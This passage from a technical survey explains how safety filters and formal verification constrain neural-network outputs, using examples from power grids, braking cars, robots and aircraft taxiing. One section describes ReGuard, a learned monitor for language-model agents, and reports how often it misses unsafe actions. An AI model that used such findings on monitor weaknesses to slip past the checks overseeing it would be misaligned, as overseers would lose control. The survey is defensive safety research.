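*Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a layer, Πnet, that projects onto convex sets by splitting the constraints into two groups that are each easy to project onto. For the generators, it would add a variable s for the total, with s = y₁ + y₂ in one group and s ≤ 100 in the other. The layer alternates between the two projections in a way that converges to the nearest point satisfying both groups. If it stops after a fixed number of steps, its output satisfies the equalities but satisfies the inequalities only approximately.

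Zhu and colleagues' layer, Convex-SKM-Net, needs only the value and slope of each constraint. It replaces each curved constraint with a flat one that touches it, moves the output towards the region that a group of these flat constraints allows, and repeats. Because the safe set is convex, the flat constraints never exclude a safe output, so no step takes the output further from any safe output. Zhu and colleagues prove that the process converges to a safe output, though not necessarily the nearest. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and unlimited steps.

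| Method | Constraints | How closely they hold | Largest measured test | Time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptNet | linear | to numerical precision | 500 variables | 0.18 s for 128 problems with 100 variables | none (speed test only) |
| HardNet | linear and independent | exactly, apart from rounding | 100 variables | 6.7 ms for the test set | 1.3% |
| Πnet | convex | equalities exactly, apart from rounding; inequalities to a tolerance | 1,000 variables | 6.3 ms for one problem | under 5% on the vast majority of problems |
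| Convex-SKM-Net | convex | to a tolerance | grid with 300 connection points | 23 or 184 ms, depending on the formulation | 0.04% |

These times come from different machines and tasks, but Zhu and colleagues ran several methods on the same problem with 100 variables. A general-purpose optimisation layer had a gap of 0.388% and took 7.2 milliseconds, Πnet had a gap of 0.331% and took 0.64 milliseconds, and their own layer had a gap of 0.190% and took 0.52 milliseconds.

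Outputs with thousands of components are therefore manageable if the safe set is convex and written as explicit constraints. A projection doesn't have to list the possible outputs. For a single linear limit, the computation grows in proportion to the number of components, so the formula for two generators would also be fast for a million. Πnet's test with 1,000 variables had 500 equalities and 500 inequalities, and the power-grid problems had up to 5,658 inequalities. Grontas and colleagues also planned a vehicle's path with about 9,000 variables and constraints, but they show example paths for that task instead of measured violations.

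A conventional solver is sometimes the better choice. On a small convex problem with 100 variables, such a solver found the optimum in 0.6 milliseconds, while Πnet took 5.5 milliseconds to approximate it.

### Solvers that stop early

A convergence proof does not guarantee a safe output if the solver runs out of time. Zhu and colleagues tested Πnet on simplified models of three power grids, with a permitted violation of 0.001. It met this tolerance in every case on a grid with 57 connection points, but in only 98.5% of cases on one with 118 and 99.2% on one with 300. FSNet, another iterative method, had an average gap of 0.112% on the largest grid but met the tolerance in only 8.5% of the 1,000 cases, so a small average gap does not rule out frequent violations. Zhu and colleagues chose FSNet's settings, and it might do better with others.

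Convex-SKM-Net met the tolerance in every test, but those tests don't prove that it always will. A designer can get a guarantee by checking each result against the constraints. With 1,000 variables and 500 linear inequalities, a computer can do this check quickly because it takes at most 500,000 multiplications. If the filter uses a fallback whenever the check fails, the guarantee no longer depends on the solver being correct. Convex-SKM-Net already reports the largest remaining violation and whether it is within the tolerance.

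The physical size of a tolerated violation depends on the program's units. If one unit represents 100 megawatts, a violation of 0.001 is 100 kilowatts. The designer can compensate by tightening an inequality, for example by lowering a limit of 100 to 99.999 so that an error of 0.001 stays within the original limit. An equality such as "generation equals demand" can't be tightened this way, so the specification has to state how large a mismatch is acceptable.

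### Reordering class scores

Projection is a poor fit for classifiers, where the order of the scores usually matters more than their size. Suppose a rule requires the first score to exceed the fourth, and the scores are 100 and 140. The nearest correction makes both 120, but a tie still breaks the rule. Leino and colleagues' self-correcting layer rearranges the existing scores instead. By trying each alternative in turn, it can also handle rules such as "the first score must exceed at least one other", which do not define a convex set.

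The accuracy theorem assumes only that, for every input, some permitted ordering ranks the correct class first. Under this assumption, the layer preserves all of the original network's correct classifications. The theorem does not guarantee that the layer fixes wrong ones.

Leino and colleagues also tested the layer on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, divided into 20 groups of five. Their rule required the five highest-scoring classes to belong to the same group. The original network broke the rule on about 98% of inputs. The layer removed every violation without reducing accuracy, and added 0.82 milliseconds per image to a network with about 24 million parameters. The worst case is much slower, because the layer may have to try every combination of the rules' alternatives, and ten rules with four alternatives each give more than a million combinations. In tests on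 randomly generated rules, however, the layer usually found a workable combination quickly.

### Non-convex sets and on/off choices

Many practical constraints are not convex. Suppose each of two generators must be either off or running at 20 to 80 megawatts, and their total output must be exactly 30. Both (30, 0) and (0, 30) are acceptable, but their midpoint, (15, 15), is not. If the network proposes (15, 15), the two acceptable outputs are equally near, so a tiny change in the proposal can switch the filter from one generator to the other.

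Trying every on/off pattern is easy for two generators, but 100 generators have about 10³⁰ patterns. Solvers can often rule out many patterns at once, but no known method is fast in the worst case. Treating the choices as continuous and rounding afterwards is quick but can violate the constraints. Amos and Kolter did this for small Sudoku puzzles, choosing the highest-scoring digit for each cell. They measured how often the solutions were right, but the method does not guarantee a valid grid.

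Collision avoidance has the same difficulty. A vehicle may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of the two paths goes through it, so the set of safe paths is not convex. Grontas and colleagues left collision avoidance between vehicles out of their planning experiments and list their method's restriction to convex sets as a limitation.

Newer methods try to repair outputs for such sets. *HardNet++* (2026) extends HardNet to nonlinear equalities and inequalities. *DiffSlack* (2026) describes an earlier method that trains a network to map the safe set onto a ball, then moves the output along a radius until it is safe. In *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections*, Chzhen and Donti (2026) train a network to represent the safe set as a simple convex shape, project outputs onto that shape, and translate the result back. They call the projection approximate,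 so a verified guardrail would still have to check the final output.

A designer can also replace the non-convex set with a convex one, but the filter is sound only if the convex set lies entirely inside the safe set. Even then, the filter is not transparent, because it changes safe outputs that fall outside the smaller set. The power-grid tests by Zhu and colleagues instead use relaxations, which are larger convex sets that contain every physically possible operating state and some impossible ones. An output can therefore satisfy all the relaxed constraints and still be impossible on the real grid.

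### Limits that conflict

Sometimes the safe set is empty. If the line can carry 100 megawatts and each generator must produce at least 60, no pair of outputs satisfies every rule. HardNet's independence condition rules out such conflicts between different quantities, which is partly why it is so restrictive. Πnet and Convex-SKM-Net accept overlapping limits, but their convergence proofs assume that a safe output exists.

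If no output satisfies all the rules, the solver runs until it reaches its step limit, the final check fails, and the fallback must break a rule too. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which rule may be broken, for example by letting a generator drop below its minimum output to avoid overloading the line. The guarantee can then be proved only for the remaining rules.

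## Filters that keep a controlled system safe over time

A projection corrects each output separately. This is enough only if every acceptable output leaves the system in a state where another acceptable output exists. Many physical systems lack this property. For example, a car keeps moving even when a filter rejects a driving command, so a command that breaks no rule now can still make a later violation unavoidable.

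### Braking in time

Suppose a network controls a car's acceleration, and the specification is that the car never hits a wall ahead. The car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 42.5 metres from the wall. It can brake at up to 5 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the filter makes a decision every 0.1 seconds.

If the car accelerates fully until the next decision, it covers 2.01 metres and reaches 20.2 m/s. It is then 40.49 metres from the wall but needs 40.80 metres to stop. Even if it brakes fully from then on, it hits the wall almost four seconds later at about 1.8 m/s. If it had held its speed instead, it would have had 40.5 metres left and needed only 40 to stop.

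A filter that checks only whether the car is touching the wall would allow the acceleration. The filter has to check the system's state, meaning the numbers that describe it at one moment (here distance and speed). A state is recoverable if some choice of commands from then on avoids a violation forever, and the filter must keep the system in recoverable states. With speed v and maximum braking b, the car's state is recoverable if the distance to the wall is at least v²/(2b).

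The rule for accelerating follows from this. In T seconds at acceleration A, the car covers Tv + AT²/2 and reaches speed v + AT, from which it needs (v + AT)²/(2b) to stop. Adding the two distances and rearranging gives the minimum distance at which the filter may allow acceleration:

**v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv)**

The first term is the braking distance at the current speed. The second is the distance travelled before the next decision plus the extra braking distance for the added speed. For this car the formula gives 40 + 1.4 × 2.01, or about 42.8 metres, so the filter allows full acceleration at 43 metres and applies full braking at 42.5.

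The proof works by induction. If the car starts in a recoverable state, full braking and any acceleration the filter allows both keep it in a recoverable state, so full braking is always available as a fallback. The proof assumes that the wall doesn't move, the brakes deliver 5 m/s², the measurements are exact and the filter never takes longer than 0.1 seconds.

For a car and a wall, algebra is enough to find the recoverable states. Other systems need a more general method.

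### Shields

A shield is a filter that software computes from a finite model of the system and a specification in temporal logic. The software treats the problem as a game in which the filter chooses an action, the surroundings choose a response, and the filter loses if the specification is ever violated. It solves the game by working backwards:

1. Mark every state that violates the specification.
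2. Mark every state in which each available action allows some response that leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

The unmarked states are the recoverable ones. At run time, the shield allows an action only if every possible response leads to an unmarked state.

For example, a toy car is some number of squares from a wall and has a speed from 0 to 3. Each turn, it raises, holds or lowers its speed by one, then moves as many squares as its new speed. It crashes if it has too few squares left. The first pass of step 2 marks three states: speed 2 with no squares left, and speed 3 with none or one. The second pass marks speed 3 with two squares left, because even if the car slows to 2, it ends the turn with no squares left. The third pass finds no more states to mark. If the car is then at speed 2 with three squares left, the shield lets it hold its speed but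 blocks acceleration, which would lead to speed 3 with no squares left.

*Shield Synthesis* (2015) notes that solving such a game takes time proportional to the number of states plus the number of possible moves, but there may be a great many states. Its shields enforce one group of rules on a system that already satisfies another group, and their worst-case complexity is exponential in the combined states of the rules to be enforced. Two rules with three states each contribute a factor of about 262,000, and a third such rule raises it to about 10¹⁶.

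*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applied shields to agents that learn by trial and error. In its experiments, the shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones. According to the paper, the method's main drawback is that someone has to supply an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. The shield's guarantee holds only if this model is an over-approximation, which includes everything the real system can do and perhaps some things it cannot. For example, if a pedestrian can run faster than the model allows, the proof does not rule out a collision.

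### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids listing the states. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive in every state the filter accepts and negative in every state it must avoid. The filter limits how quickly h may fall:

**rate of change of h ≥ −αh**

Here α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The closer h gets to 0, the more slowly it is allowed to fall, and at 0 it cannot fall at all. If h starts positive, it stays above a curve that shrinks exponentially towards 0 without reaching it.

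For many machines, the state x changes at a rate p(x) + q(x)u, where u is the command. The condition is then linear in u, so the filter can find the nearest permitted command to the network's proposal y by solving a small quadratic program at each step:

**minimise ‖u − y‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(p(x) + q(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)**

Here ∇h(x) is the slope of h in each direction. This is the same projection as for a fixed linear limit, except that the limit changes with the state.

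The designer's main task is to find a suitable h. For the car, the distance left over after full braking, h = distance − v²/(2b), works better than the distance to the wall. The distance to the wall changes at the rate −v, which the command does not directly affect, so the condition would not limit the command. With the leftover distance as h, the condition becomes u ≤ b(αh/v − 1). When h is at least 0, the right-hand side is at least −b, so full braking satisfies the condition and the quadratic program has a solution.

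At 20 m/s and 42.5 metres, h is 2.5. If the network outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s², the filter changes it to braking at 4.375 m/s² when α is 1, or reduces it to 1.25 m/s² when α is 10. A small α makes the filter intervene early and often, and a large one lets the car approach the limit quickly.

The guarantee depends on the equations of motion, an exact measurement of the state, and a filter that corrects the command continuously. If the filter instead allows an acceleration of 1.25 m/s² and the car holds it for 0.1 seconds, h falls to about −0.008, which leaves the car about 8 millimetres short of the distance it needs to stop. The braking rule avoids this problem because it includes the delay T, and it would have required 42.508 metres for that acceleration. A designer who uses a barrier function on a digital controller has to add a margin for the time between decisions.

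### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the recoverable states for a given model instead of relying on a designer to guess a suitable function. It starts from a margin c(x), which is positive in safe states and negative in violations, such as the distance to the wall. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that the system will ever have if the controller does its best and disturbances such as wind do their worst. It satisfies:

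**V(x) = min( c(x), max over u of min over w of V(next state) )**

Here u is the command and w is the disturbance. Software starts with V equal to c at every state, then applies the equation repeatedly until the values converge. The recoverable states are those where V is at least 0.

Under its switching rule, the filter releases the proposed command if V stays at or above 0 in the next state for every permitted disturbance. Otherwise, it issues the command that gives the highest V under the worst permitted disturbance. For the car without disturbances, V is the distance left over after full braking. Accelerating from 42.5 metres would bring V to −0.31, so the filter orders full braking. It intervenes as late as possible and then as hard as possible, whereas the barrier function adjusts commands earlier and more gently.

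The permitted disturbances can change whether a state counts as safe. Suppose the calculation allows for a wet road that reduces the maximum braking to 4 m/s². The car now needs 50 metres to stop, so V at 42.5 metres is −7.5 and the state is unrecoverable. The guarantee does not cover ice, where braking may be weaker still.

The usual way to compute V is to store it on a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions:

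| Dimensions | Example | Cells with 100 points per dimension | Storage at 4 bytes per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | distance and speed | 10⁴ | 40 kilobytes |
| 3 | position on a plane and heading | 10⁶ | 4 megabytes |
| 6 | position and velocity in space | 10¹² | 4 terabytes |

The software also has to update every cell many times, comparing different commands and disturbances in each update. It does this work before deployment, so the filter can be fast. Because the software interpolates between grid points, a strict guarantee needs a bound on the interpolation error. Barrier functions need no grid, but somebody has to find the function h and prove that a permitted command always exists.

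### Checking the model at run time

The proofs behind these filters all assume that their model of the system is right, and the filters do not test that assumption. ModelPlex, a method Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, derives such a test from the proof. An engineer first models the controller and the physics, such as the braking rule and the car's equations of motion, and uses a theorem prover to show that the car never hits the wall. ModelPlex then works out which pairs of successive measurements the model allows. It uses further proof steps to remove the differential equations, leaving arithmetic conditions that a program can evaluate while the car is driving.

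One set of conditions requires the controller to command either full braking or, if the distance is at least what the formula requires, an acceleration of at most A. Another set, covering the physics, requires that no more than T seconds have passed since the last measurement and that the speed and distance have changed as the command implies.

Suppose the filter commands full braking at 20 m/s, which should reduce the speed to 19.5 m/s after 0.1 seconds. If the sensor reads 19.7 instead, the monitor detects after a single step that the brakes delivered only 3 m/s². At that rate the car needs about 65 metres to stop instead of 38.

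As long as every measurement passes, the car has behaved like the model and the proved property has held. Once a measurement fails, the monitor can trigger a fallback, but the proof that the fallback works relies on the same model. If the car on ice is 40 metres from the wall, no command can stop it in time. The engineer must also include measurement error in the model, because real readings never match the equations exactly. A larger allowance for error causes fewer false alarms but requires the car to keep a greater distance from the wall.

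### When the state comes from a camera

A filter that needs the car's position cannot use a camera image directly, and one solution is to keep the camera out of the safety decision. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) splits a robot's controller into two networks. The large network takes the image and the user's instruction and passes a short list of numbers to the small one. The small network also receives direct measurements, such as laser distances to nearby obstacles, and outputs the action. Verification software finds the measurements for which this action satisfies the safety rules whatever the large network passes on. For all other measurements, a shield checks the action and replaces it if necessary.

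In a simulated indoor task with a large network that other researchers had trained, the shield reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 2.7% to 0. It changed only 1.13% of actions, but the robot's success rate fell from 80.1% to 68.2%. On a physical robot, five of 18 episodes without the shield ended in a collision, and none of the 18 with it did. The success rate was 61.1% in both cases. These results are encouraging, but 18 episodes are too few to show that collisions are rare. A robot that collided in 15% of episodes would still have about a 5% chance of completing 18 without a collision.

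The guarantee is statistical because the verification software samples the small network's inputs. Corsi and colleagues set it so that, with 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified region by volume breaks the rules. But a robot does not visit all inputs equally. If it spends 50 times the average amount of time in the faulty part of the region, their bound allows violations in about 20% of steps. The rules also only forbid certain actions for certain sensor readings, which suits the simulated indoor robot because it reaches each commanded speed at once and moves at most 6.3 centimetres between decisions. A fast car would need rules that account for its braking distance.

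*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) presents a filter for systems in which a network estimates the state from a camera image. It protects the system even if an attacker has altered every pixel by a small amount. At each step, a verification tool calculates how far such changes could have moved the network's estimate. The filter adds the network's ordinary error, which gives a box that must contain the true state. It releases the proposed command only if V stays at or above 0 for every state in the box and every permitted disturbance. Otherwise it chooses the command with the best worst case over the box.

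Rober and colleagues tested this on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s along a runway that extends 10 metres to each side of the centreline. The network received 8-by-16-pixel images. An attack that changed pixel values by up to 0.021 steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway, but the aircraft with the filter stayed on it. Each step took about 0.032 seconds. They also simulated 100,000 paths consistent with the altered images, and all stayed on the runway.

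At one point in this test, the box extended beyond the recoverable states, so no command was safe for every state in it. The theorem covers such cases if all the endangered states in the box are near the same edge of the runway, so that steering in one direction helps them all. The true state was recoverable at the previous step, so it has some safe command. The filter steers at least as far in the helpful direction as that command does, so its command is also safe. If the box reached both edges, steering right could keep the aircraft on the runway in one state and lead it off the runway in another. The filter therefore has to check at run time that the box is small enough.

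The theorem also depends on the model of motion, the assumed strength of the attack, and a limit on the network's error without an attack. Rober and colleagues propose to establish that limit by calibration after training, but calibration on sample images cannot rule out a larger error on an unusual view of the runway. The theorem covers only systems with one control input, or systems that split into parts with one input each, and computing V still requires a grid.

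Several barrier-function methods also allow for measurement error. In a one-dimensional test with a large error, one found no command that satisfied its condition, and two others no longer guaranteed the original limits. The comparison somewhat favours the new filter because the older methods were not designed to handle attacks.

### Filters in a learned latent space

For some failures, nobody can write down the margin or the equations of motion. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that must lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. Once the arm has pulled the closed end up too fast, the sweets will fall out whatever it does next, even though none have fallen yet.

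Their filter learns everything the classical method takes as given. An encoder network compresses each camera image into a list of numbers called a latent. A second network, the world model, learns from recordings how an action changes the latent. A third network learns from labelled images which latents show a failure. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, then produces an approximate V and a recovery policy from sequences that the world model predicts. In one experiment the latent has 544 numbers, so a grid with 100 points per dimension would have 10¹⁰⁸⁸ points.

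Nakamura and colleagues compared this filter with exact calculations on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. From 250 starting states in which the exact controller could avoid a collision, the learned recovery policy succeeded in 240 using images, and a policy given the car's true state succeeded in 246. In a simulated task where an arm had to lift a block from between two others, a neighbouring block fell in 36% of runs without the filter and 20% with it. On the real arm, a poorly trained controller often spilled about 85% of the bag's contents. With the filter, it spilled less than 5% in all but one of the runs where anything fell out.

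This is strong evidence that the method helps, but it does not prove safety. Nakamura and colleagues write that even an exactly computed V would give an assurance only with respect to the training data. In one test, they trained the world model without any right turns, and the filter labelled states as unsafe if the car needed to turn right to escape. That error made the filter too cautious, but other errors in a world model could cause the filter to label unsafe states as safe.

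In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that moved 1.5 times as fast in a slippery area as it had in the training data. An earlier filter, from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), compares the predictions of several networks and treats strong disagreement as a sign of danger. In the slippery area all the networks made the same mistake, so they did not disagree, and the car hit an obstacle.

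Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent with the one the encoder produces from the next image. If recent predictions were wrong, the filter searches a larger region around the next prediction and uses the lowest V it finds there. They tested four filters in 480 runs in which a robot arm replayed recorded actions for throwing a tomato into a bin. When the world model received delayed images, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others.

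Cao and Bansal's theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius of the search region. With the settings of the robot experiment, the limit is 45% of steps in a long run, and it holds with a probability of only 75%. They say their method provides no formal safety guarantee.

### Information missing from the latent

Even a perfect value function cannot make a filter reliable if the encoder discards the information that distinguishes safe states from unsafe ones. If a safe state and an unsafe one have the same latent, any filter that uses only the latent and the proposed action must make the same decision in both. It then either accepts a dangerous action in one state or refuses a safe action in the other.

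Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured this effect in a simulated maze. They built three filters to check proposed pushes on a ball, which must not touch the walls or a block that appears only in the camera image. They used recorded dangerous actions to set each filter's threshold so that it would accept a new dangerous action with a probability of at most 2%.

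| Source of the latent | Safe actions refused | Accepted share of dangers caused by the block | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model trained partly on safety labels | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

The planner also reached 72% of goals without a filter, but 37% of its episodes ended at a wall and 11% at the block. With the separate encoder these shares fell to 6% and 1%. (For the planner runs, this filter used a slightly different classifier, which refused 19.4% of safe actions.)

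All three filters accepted about 2% of dangerous actions overall, as intended. But the first accepted 15.3% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block, since its latent contained almost no information about the block. Mootz and colleagues tested this filter on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, where the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. A filter can therefore meet a limit on its average error and still have a much higher error rate for one kind of danger.

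The 2% limit applies to each dangerous proposal, not to a whole journey. If errors are independent and the planner proposes 35 dangerous actions, the chance that the filter accepts at least one is about half. The limit also assumes that these proposals resemble the calibration data, but that data came from random actions, and a planner chooses its actions deliberately. The results come from one maze and one world model.

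### Language-model agents

Pandya, Bland and colleagues extend these filters to generative models in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025). They treat the text a language-model agent has received and produced as the agent's latent, and fine-tune a one-billion-parameter language model to estimate V and propose a recovery action. The resulting filter, ReGuard, can supervise other language models without access to their parameters.

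In one test, an agent has to bring a shopping cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. Removing a cheap item breaks no rule but may leave too few removals to get under the budget, just as a short burst of acceleration can use up a car's braking distance. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts. GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, did equally well without special training.

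In a driving test, the agent received a text description of its position and the obstacles. ReGuard failed in 18.8% of runs, compared with 13.2% for a similar filter that received the true state. GPT-5 failed in 59.4% when it did the same job with minimal reasoning. The test included no models from 2026.

Another comparison shows why the filter has to look further ahead than the next action. Pandya and colleagues trained a recovery policy that reached the goal safely in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way. Pairing it with a learned monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash was not much safer than leaving the agent unprotected, because the monitor switched to the recovery policy after the crash had become unavoidable.

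ReGuard's estimate of V is also too optimistic. It flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy could not prevent a failure. No theorem bounds this error, because training only approximates V. The method also needs a simulator that reliably shows the consequences of each action, and Pandya and colleagues say many agent tasks still lack one.

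## Verifying the neural network itself

A filter needs no proof about the network, but it must be able to check each output against the specification. It cannot check robustness this way, because robustness depends on what the network would have done with slightly different inputs. A filter may also be a neural network itself, such as a classifier that flags harmful text. In both cases, a guarantee requires a proof about a network.

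### The question a verifier answers

A verification tool, or verifier, takes a network f, a region P of inputs and a description of the unsafe outputs. It then tries to answer one question:

**Is there an input x in P for which f(x) is unsafe?**

If the verifier finds such an input, anyone can confirm the counterexample by running the network on it. If the verifier shows that none exists, the network is safe on all of P. The verifier may also run out of time and return no answer.

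For ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, P is a range of distances, angles and speeds. For an image classifier, P usually contains every image within a small distance of a given one, and an output is unsafe if the predicted class changes. If no image in P produces an unsafe output, the network is called locally robust around the given image, though it may still assign that image the wrong class.

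### Exact search

Much of the research concerns networks built from the function relu(x) = max(0, x). Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies this function, so there are two cases: it passes the sum on unchanged or outputs 0. Once the case for every neuron is fixed, the whole network is a linear formula, and a standard solver can quickly decide whether any input in P gives an unsafe output. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

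Reluplex, a verifier that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoids most of these combinations. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and solves only the linear constraints. If a ReLU's output doesn't match its input, Reluplex adjusts one of them and continues. It splits the search into two cases only when the same ReLU keeps needing adjustment.

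The original ACAS Xu checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools have since solved all 186 standard ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The tools proved the property in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47.

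### Bounds and splitting

Modern verifiers avoid much of the case analysis by calculating bounds on the output. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, passes a range of values through the network layer by layer. Consider a tiny network that computes the absolute value of its input:

**|x| = relu(x) + relu(−x)**

Suppose a network's output is the sum of two terms that depend on an input x between −1 and 1, and an output above 1.5 is unsafe. The true maximum output is 1. Interval arithmetic bounds each term between 0 and 1, so it bounds their sum between 0 and 2. This is an over-approximation, because the two terms can never both be 1. The bound is sound, but too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

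Splitting the region at zero solves the problem. If x is between 0 and 1, the second term is 0 and the sum is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first term is 0 and the sum is again at most 1. The two halves cover the whole region, so the verifier has proved that the output never exceeds 1.

A verifier can also get tighter bounds by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If x lies between l and u, where l < 0 < u, then relu(x) is at most u(x − l)/(u − l). In the example, this gives upper bounds of (x + 1)/2 for the first term and (1 − x)/2 for the second. When the verifier adds them, x cancels out and the bound is 1, without any splitting. The method is more precise because it tracks how both terms depend on the same input. The line below each ReLU can have any slope from 0 to 1, and some tools adjust these slopes to tighten the result.

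Straight-line bounds are not always exact. On the same region, relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5) has a true maximum of 0.5, but the best upper bound from straight lines is 0.75. As before, splitting the region at zero gives the exact maximum.

Branch-and-bound combines the two ideas. The verifier calculates bounds for the whole region and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it splits the problem, either by dividing the input region or by treating one ReLU's active and inactive cases separately, and calculates new bounds for each part. It discards the parts it has proved safe and keeps splitting the rest. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, can process thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor.

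### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof translates the logic problem 3-SAT into a question about a network. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c".

One translation represents each variable by an input between 0 and 1. For the condition above, a neuron computes relu(1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which is 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails. For each variable x, two more neurons compute relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 0.5), which is 0 only if x is 0 or 1. The verifier then looks for an input that makes all these quantities 0. A verifier that always answered quickly could solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

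The result concerns the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. In the 2025 competition, three tools solved all 100 problems in a set built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. The result also leaves room for fast methods that sometimes return no answer, such as calculating bounds without splitting. It doesn't apply to a run-time filter that only has to check one output.

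One run of the network is enough to confirm a counterexample, but no known general method gives a short, easily checked proof that none exists. A user who is told that a network is safe therefore has to either trust the verifier or check a proof that may be very long.

### What current tools can verify

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for verifiers. The most recent detailed results are from 2025, when seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems. (The organisers' website, VNN-COMP's *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, lists another round for July 2026 in Lisbon.) A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had these results on six of the sets:

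| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s each | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s each | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s each | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s each | 175 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s each | 125 of 200 |
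| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | at most 6 hours in total | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are by far the smallest image networks in the table, but they had the lowest share of solved problems. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The transformers tested had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The property allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range. No tool found a counterexample in any of the 200 problems, but 75 remain unsolved, and whether the networks are robust in those cases is unknown.

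VGG16 is much larger, but some of its problems allowed only a single pixel to change. For the transformers and the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers, the designers of the problem sets removed images that simple bounds could already verify, so the share of problems solved does not show how often verification would succeed on ordinary images.

Memory also limits the size of network that can be verified. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note that the weights of one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take up about 4 gigabytes. The verifier uses more memory to store its bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of sharing the load between two graphics processors.

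The first method splits both the weights and the calculation of the bounds. It cut peak memory on each processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes, but it has to use interval arithmetic for some intermediate neurons. On networks that classify handwritten digits, the bounds were practically unchanged with two layers, but were looser by up to 5.6 with four layers and 792 with six. They were still sound, but bounds that loose are unlikely to prove anything useful.

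The second method splits only the stored weights and reassembles each layer when it is needed. It cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks without changing the bounds, and with it the verifier completed a proof for the larger of the two CIFAR-100 networks. During branch-and-bound, however, most of the memory went to the adjustable slopes, which this method doesn't split. Extra memory also doesn't change the number of cases the verifier must check.

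Designers can avoid the size problem by verifying only a small part of the system, as Corsi and colleagues did with the small network that chooses their robot's actions.

### From one decision to the whole journey

A network can pass every check and still fail in use, because these checks usually concern one decision at a time. Suppose a network drives the car from the braking example, and a verifier proves that it brakes fully whenever the wall is within 10 metres. At 20 m/s the car needs 40 metres to stop, so it can hit the wall even though the network satisfies this property. The ACAS Xu properties also constrain single advisories, so proving any number of them doesn't show that two aircraft stay apart over a series of advisories.

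Some tools analyse the network together with the physical system it controls, calculating which states that system could reach over time. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer write in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that these guarantees typically cover seconds rather than minutes or hours. That is too short for cruise control, which should stay safe however long the trip lasts.

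Their own method, VerSAILLE, derives the right property for the network from a proof about the whole system. It has four steps:

1. An engineer describes a range of permitted actions for each state and proves that any controller that stays within it keeps the system safe for unlimited time. The proof includes an invariant, a condition on the state that holds throughout.
2. ModelPlex, the method that derives run-time checks from such proofs, turns the permitted range into an arithmetic condition on the state and the action.
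3. A verifier looks for a state that satisfies the invariant but in which the network's action violates the condition.
4. If there is no such state, the safety proof also applies to the system with the network in control.

For the car, the invariant is that the wall is at least the braking distance away, and the condition is the braking rule that the filter checks every 0.1 seconds. VerSAILLE proves in advance that the network always obeys this rule, so the car would not need the filter. The proof still assumes that the brakes and road behave as in the model.

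The condition contains the square of the speed, but standard verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second tool, Mosaic, which replaces nonlinear constraints with linear approximations, runs a standard verifier, and then checks possible counterexamples exactly.

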